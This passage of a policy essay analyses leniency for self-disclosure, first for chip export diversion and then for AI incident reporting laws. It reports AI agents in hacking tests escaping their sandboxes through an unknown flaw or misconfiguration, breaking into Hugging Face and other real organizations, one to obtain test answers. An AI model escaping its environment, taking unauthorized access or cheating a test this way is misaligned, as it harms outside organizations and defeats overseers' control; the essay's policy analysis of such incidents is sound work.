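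Rewards for employees who report violations could persuade a company to disclose, even if few employees ever collect one. Suppose BIS has a 10 percent chance of finding a violation unaided, and five employees know about it, each with an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it. The company's chance of being caught is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent, just below the 50 percent at which a halved penalty makes disclosure worthwhile. If rewards raise each employee's chance of reporting to 20 percent, the company's risk rises to about 71 percent. A company that acted alone would then face a risk similar to the one a cartel member faces from partners who might confess first.

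However, the bill could also work against self-disclosure. To earn an award, the information must be "not known to the Secretary from any other source". An employee who warns the company first could lose the award if the company then discloses, so it is safer to go straight to BIS. Grunewald points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission's program, the model for the bill, can still pay an employee who reported internally when the company goes on to report itself. The Senate text has no such provision. Compliance and audit staff usually cannot collect an award unless at least 120 days have passed since they raised the matter inside the company, which gives the company time to disclose first. Other employees, such as salesmen and warehouse managers, have no such waiting period, and a tip from one of them could lead BIS to open an inquiry and end the company's chance of credit.

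Awards also depend on the fines BIS actually collects. On a $100 million shipment by a large server maker, the maximum fine would be $200 million and the award $20 million to $60 million. For the reseller with $2 million in assets, the award could be at most $600,000, and BIS might need a foreign government's help to collect anything. The program would therefore work best against large companies with a US presence, which are also the most likely to respond to leniency.

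BIS would need staff to read the tips. Grunewald wrote in June 2025 that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS's funding for 2026 has since risen 23 percent, according to IAPS, but Troutman Pepper Locke reports that the agency lost nearly all of its most experienced senior staff within a year.

### What past whistleblowers did

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what makes people come forward. It uses 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and coded from interviews and press reports. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80 percent of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Money motivated 27 percent,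 but only four of the 30 had used an official process that could have paid them, so the study is weak evidence of how people would respond to a large reward. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent, and four people received death threats.

The most useful finding for self-disclosure is that half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went to someone outside it. When an employee reported inside first, the organization had a warning and time to disclose. The study cannot show how often ignored employees go outside, because it includes only people who eventually succeeded in exposing something, not those who complained once and gave up. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and also that famous cases probably underrepresent anonymous whistleblowers, who made up 13 percent of the sample.

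They recommend awards of 10 to 30 percent, or more if fines are too low, since an employee at a leading AI company may give up a very lucrative career. They also propose special visas for foreign whistleblowers, which would suit chip diversion better than most offenses. Their warning about staffing is also relevant to BIS. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people.

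### Replacing confession with routine reports

The government could instead require companies to report information before anyone suspects a violation. BIS took a step in this direction after the TSMC case with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for foundries and chip packagers. The rule presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless the exporter can show otherwise. It also introduced quarterly reporting for chip designers with "authorized" status, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. A foundry in TSMC's position would now have to establish what it was making, and for whom, before it shipped, rather than wait for someone to take apart the finished product.

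BIS went further in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The rule waives this requirement for recipients with US headquarters or a US parent if certain reports are filed. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter therefore reports in exchange for a faster sale, whether or not it has done anything wrong. The reports won't stop a determined liar, but they give BIS a record to compare with inspections and tips.

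The same rule closes much of the remote-access gap. It requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing capacity, equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) notes an exemption, also conditional on reporting, for computing used only for commercial recommender systems.

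Data centers that already serve such customers and want to continue have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, or they risk losing access to future chips. Applicants will presumably have to tell BIS about business it may not have known about. This resembles a disclosure program with a deadline, and the threatened loss of supply may matter more to a data center than a fine. But the legal risk is unclear. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of some earlier arrangements "contestable," so an operator could worry that its application will be read as a confession.

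The Chip Security Act, another bill, would make diversion easier to detect physically. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. This could be a location check built into the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a site expecting an audit could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. In November 2026 Congress was negotiating the bill as part of the annual defense legislation.

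Location checks would do more than a larger fine to change the incentive to disclose. If a chip designer received the results, it could no longer say it had no way of knowing where its chips were, and it would have to assume that BIS could obtain the same data. But a reseller that cannot pay the fine would still gain nothing from confessing, even if it expected to be caught.

Neither the whistleblower bill nor the November rule changes what a company receives for disclosing its own violation, so a chip exporter still gets the same halved base penalty as any other exporter. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, that is too small a reward for disclosing diversion that BIS would be unlikely to discover. BIS could follow their advice and offer more when it has no lead, but it would then have to persuade companies that it will treat a report about chips in China more leniently than the published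 cases suggest.

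## Should AI developers receive leniency for reporting incidents and violations?

A chip exporter that discloses a violation admits that it broke a rule and hopes for a smaller fine. An AI developer could do the same, for example if it skipped a safety test required by law. But a developer may also have an AI incident to report, an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, without having broken any rule. In that case it faces no fine, and reduced penalties don't help with the lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation it worries about.

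Mandatory reporting blurs this distinction, because a developer that hides an incident it had to report commits a violation. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws for developers of the most capable AI models, which the two states call frontier models.

### What developers already have to report

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
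| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

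California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* sets out its deadlines. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) called the RAISE Act's fines modest and reported that the governor had pushed for lower ones. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026.

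The state laws cover less than their titles suggest, and SB 53 leaves out many alarming events. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control or a theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if it causes death or injury. They must also report when a catastrophic risk materializes, or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

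Reports under SB 53 are partly confidential. The law, as the California Legislature passed it, exempts them from public records requests, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The exemption limits publicity but doesn't stop an agency that receives a report from investigating the company.

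### The agents that left their test environments

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. (An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. It had intended the test environment to have no open internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched code packages for them, got online, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

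OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), California later alleged in a complaint that OpenAI learned of the attack only days afterwards, from Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own network without realizing it was connected to an attack on Hugging Face. Under a timing rule like BIS's, the order of events could determine whether a company earned any credit for disclosure.

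Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, responded by searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organizations. Claude had been told in the tests that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

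Leniency programs try to encourage this sort of search, which Anthropic carried out without any promise of leniency. OpenAI's announcement may have substituted for such a promise by raising the question of whether other developers had the same problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

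SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the attack on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general also sued on November 16, under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. OpenAI replied that the attorney general's suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

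California wants a fine of $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that its agents had escaped its control in more than 80 incidents, but had told the public about only 27. If a court counted one violation per incident by each entity, the fines would total about $400,000, and halving them would save OpenAI $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of users OpenAI misled. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, and a discount on the fines would not affect those demands.

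Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

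None of this proves that disclosure caused the investigations. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so officials would probably have looked for the culprit anyway. Anthropic's disclosure more likely mattered, because its victims had noticed nothing. Yet the Commission's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so Anthropic might have received one regardless. A developer with an unreported incident may still take the wrong lesson from what happened to the companies that came forward, because it cannot see what would have happened had they kept quiet.

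The EU cases also show how hard it can be for a developer to know whether it has a violation to disclose. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents, while Bloomberg's sources said they could count as a failure to assess risks.

### Leniency when reporting is compulsory

Some leniency programs give no credit for disclosures that the law requires, because they aren't voluntary. The EPA's Audit Policy, for example, excludes violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. But a regulator can still forgive a late report, as the EPA did when GTE admitted that it had failed to make required notifications. It can also reduce the penalty for another violation that the report reveals. Under SB 53, large developers can be fined for not following their own published safety frameworks,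 and California could reduce that fine for a developer that admitted the violation.

The AI Act allows leniency for self-reporting in some cases. Under Article 99(7), the factors authorities consider when deciding on fines for companies that supply or use AI systems include how they learned of the infringement, and in particular whether the company reported it. The article doesn't specify a discount, so a company can't calculate how much reporting would reduce its fine.

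Article 101, which covers fines on developers of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, has no such provision. It directs the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and the commitments a developer has made. The Commission could presumably treat self-reporting as relevant to proportionality, but nothing in the text guarantees this. The provision seems more needed here, because outsiders are least able to see these developers' internal tests. The Commission could help by publishing guidance on how much credit it would give for self-reporting.

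Whether such credit would change a developer's decision depends on the size of the fine. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $10 million in legal fees and lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 5 percent chance that the authorities will find out, in which case it pays the same $10 million plus a fine for not reporting. With a $1 million fine under SB 53, silence costs an average of $550,000 (5 percent of $11 million). On these figures, the developer won't report even if fines are forgiven altogether, because most of its losses would come from legal fees and lost business. Under the AI Act, a developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion could face a fine of $900 million, which raises the average cost of silence to about $45 million. Reporting is then cheaper unless the report itself exposes the developer to a fine of similar size, in which case leniency would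 be useful.

### Protecting what a company reports

If a developer mainly fears how others will use its report, a government can restrict that use. The US has done this in aviation for fifty years. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report their mistakes to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up its own reporting program in 1975 but soon had NASA collect the reports instead, believing that people would speak more freely to a third party.

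The FAA doesn't use reports filed with NASA to punish the people who filed them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it still records the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension for anyone who reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years.

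Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who the pilot is, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so the details of an incident may identify the company even if its name is removed. The FAA has a separate program for airlines and other companies, which is more like BIS's. Under that program, the FAA forgoes a fine if the company reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause.

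*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to governments, independent experts and one another. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds its models. Information about risks and incidents would also go to experts and to developers that contribute reports of their own. The scheme could remove a company's name from damaging reports before experts and competitors see them, but governments would know who had reported. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers might sometimes guess which company it was.

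Kolt and colleagues also suggest safe harbors, legal rules that would protect developers from liability arising from their reports, and cite environmental and financial regulation as models. Of the recent proposals, this is the closest to export-style leniency, but they don't specify which violations a safe harbor would cover or whether it would reduce a fine or remove it. They note that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less, the problem Arlen and Kraakman found with monitoring.

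The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, also recommended incident reporting, along with a safe harbor for outside researchers who test models in good faith. The safe harbor could uncover more problems, and so make developers more afraid of detection, but it gives no leniency to developers that report their own problems.

An industry proposal has a different weakness, since companies can't agree among themselves to waive a public fine or stop a victim from suing. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents it as a way for organizations to learn confidentially from security incidents and near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue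 AI agents* (2026), members would have to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Unless a law protects these records, they could become evidence against the company that kept them.

Congress could provide that protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the riskiest models to report incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. It covers attempts by a model to escape human control, theft of model weights, and dangerous new capabilities, even if no one has been harmed yet. It also covers near misses that the developer's safeguards did nothing to prevent. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. In the earlier example, if silence counts as a continuing violation,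 90 days of it could cost $180 million. That raises the average cost of silence to $9.5 million, just below the $10 million cost of reporting.

In return, no one could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil or criminal case, and governments could not use the information in it to bring an enforcement action. The Commerce Department could still act on that information to prevent a danger to the public, and courts could still hold the developer liable for the incident based on evidence from elsewhere. The bill does not offer the penalty discount that BIS gives for reporting, so a developer that reports would face the same penalty for the underlying conduct as one that stays silent.

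### How much protection is too much?

Leniency could excuse serious harm. Most programs guard against this by excluding the worst cases, as the FAA does with accidents. An AI program with the same exclusion would miss the incidents a government most needs to hear about. If limited to minor incidents, it might also fill up with paperwork violations, as the EPA's did. Moran's bill handles the problem better because it would not excuse any violations. Under such a law, Hugging Face's own evidence of the attack could still have supported a case against OpenAI, regardless of what OpenAI had reported.

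Anthropic's incidents would be a harder test for leniency, because the two organizations it reached had not known about them. Without the company's report, the government might have had no case. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a regulator should be most lenient in such cases, but they are also where leniency is most likely to let a company escape punishment for something serious. Leniency still seems worthwhile if nobody would otherwise find out, as long as the victims learn what happened and can claim compensation.

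A regulator can't waive those private claims, and a company that expects to pay large damages may not care about a smaller fine. A legislature can do more. Moran's bill would keep the report, and anything the company wrote solely to prepare it, out of private lawsuits. Plaintiffs could still demand the original test logs, which existed before the report. That seems a fair balance, but a developer would still face much of the legal risk that makes it reluctant to report. The bill also offers limited protection from publicity. It would exempt reports from public records laws, but the Commerce Department would have to notify ten congressional leaders of each one.

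Broad definitions could leave the government with too many trivial reports. Moran's bill covers any behavior "expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight". It excludes behavior that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, if the model is not in public use and would not behave similarly after release. But it sets no minimum level of seriousness for models in use. If people had 100 million conversations a day with a model and one in a million contained such behavior, the developer would have to report 100 incidents every day. The bill directs the Commerce Department to minimize ambiguity and undue burden when it writes the rules. The department could also let developers report minor incidents quarterly, as BIS does for minor violations.

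The low chance of detection is harder to fix. If that chance is 5 percent, then under the standard model the penalty discount must be at least 95 percent, which is close to a full pardon, and the developer could still be sued. A government could instead make silence riskier by requiring developers to keep test logs and let independent auditors inspect them, or by rewarding employees who report what their company has hidden. California's complaint suggests that outside pressure can greatly increase disclosure. If its figures are right, OpenAI acknowledged about three times as many incidents to the state's investigators as it had disclosed to the public.
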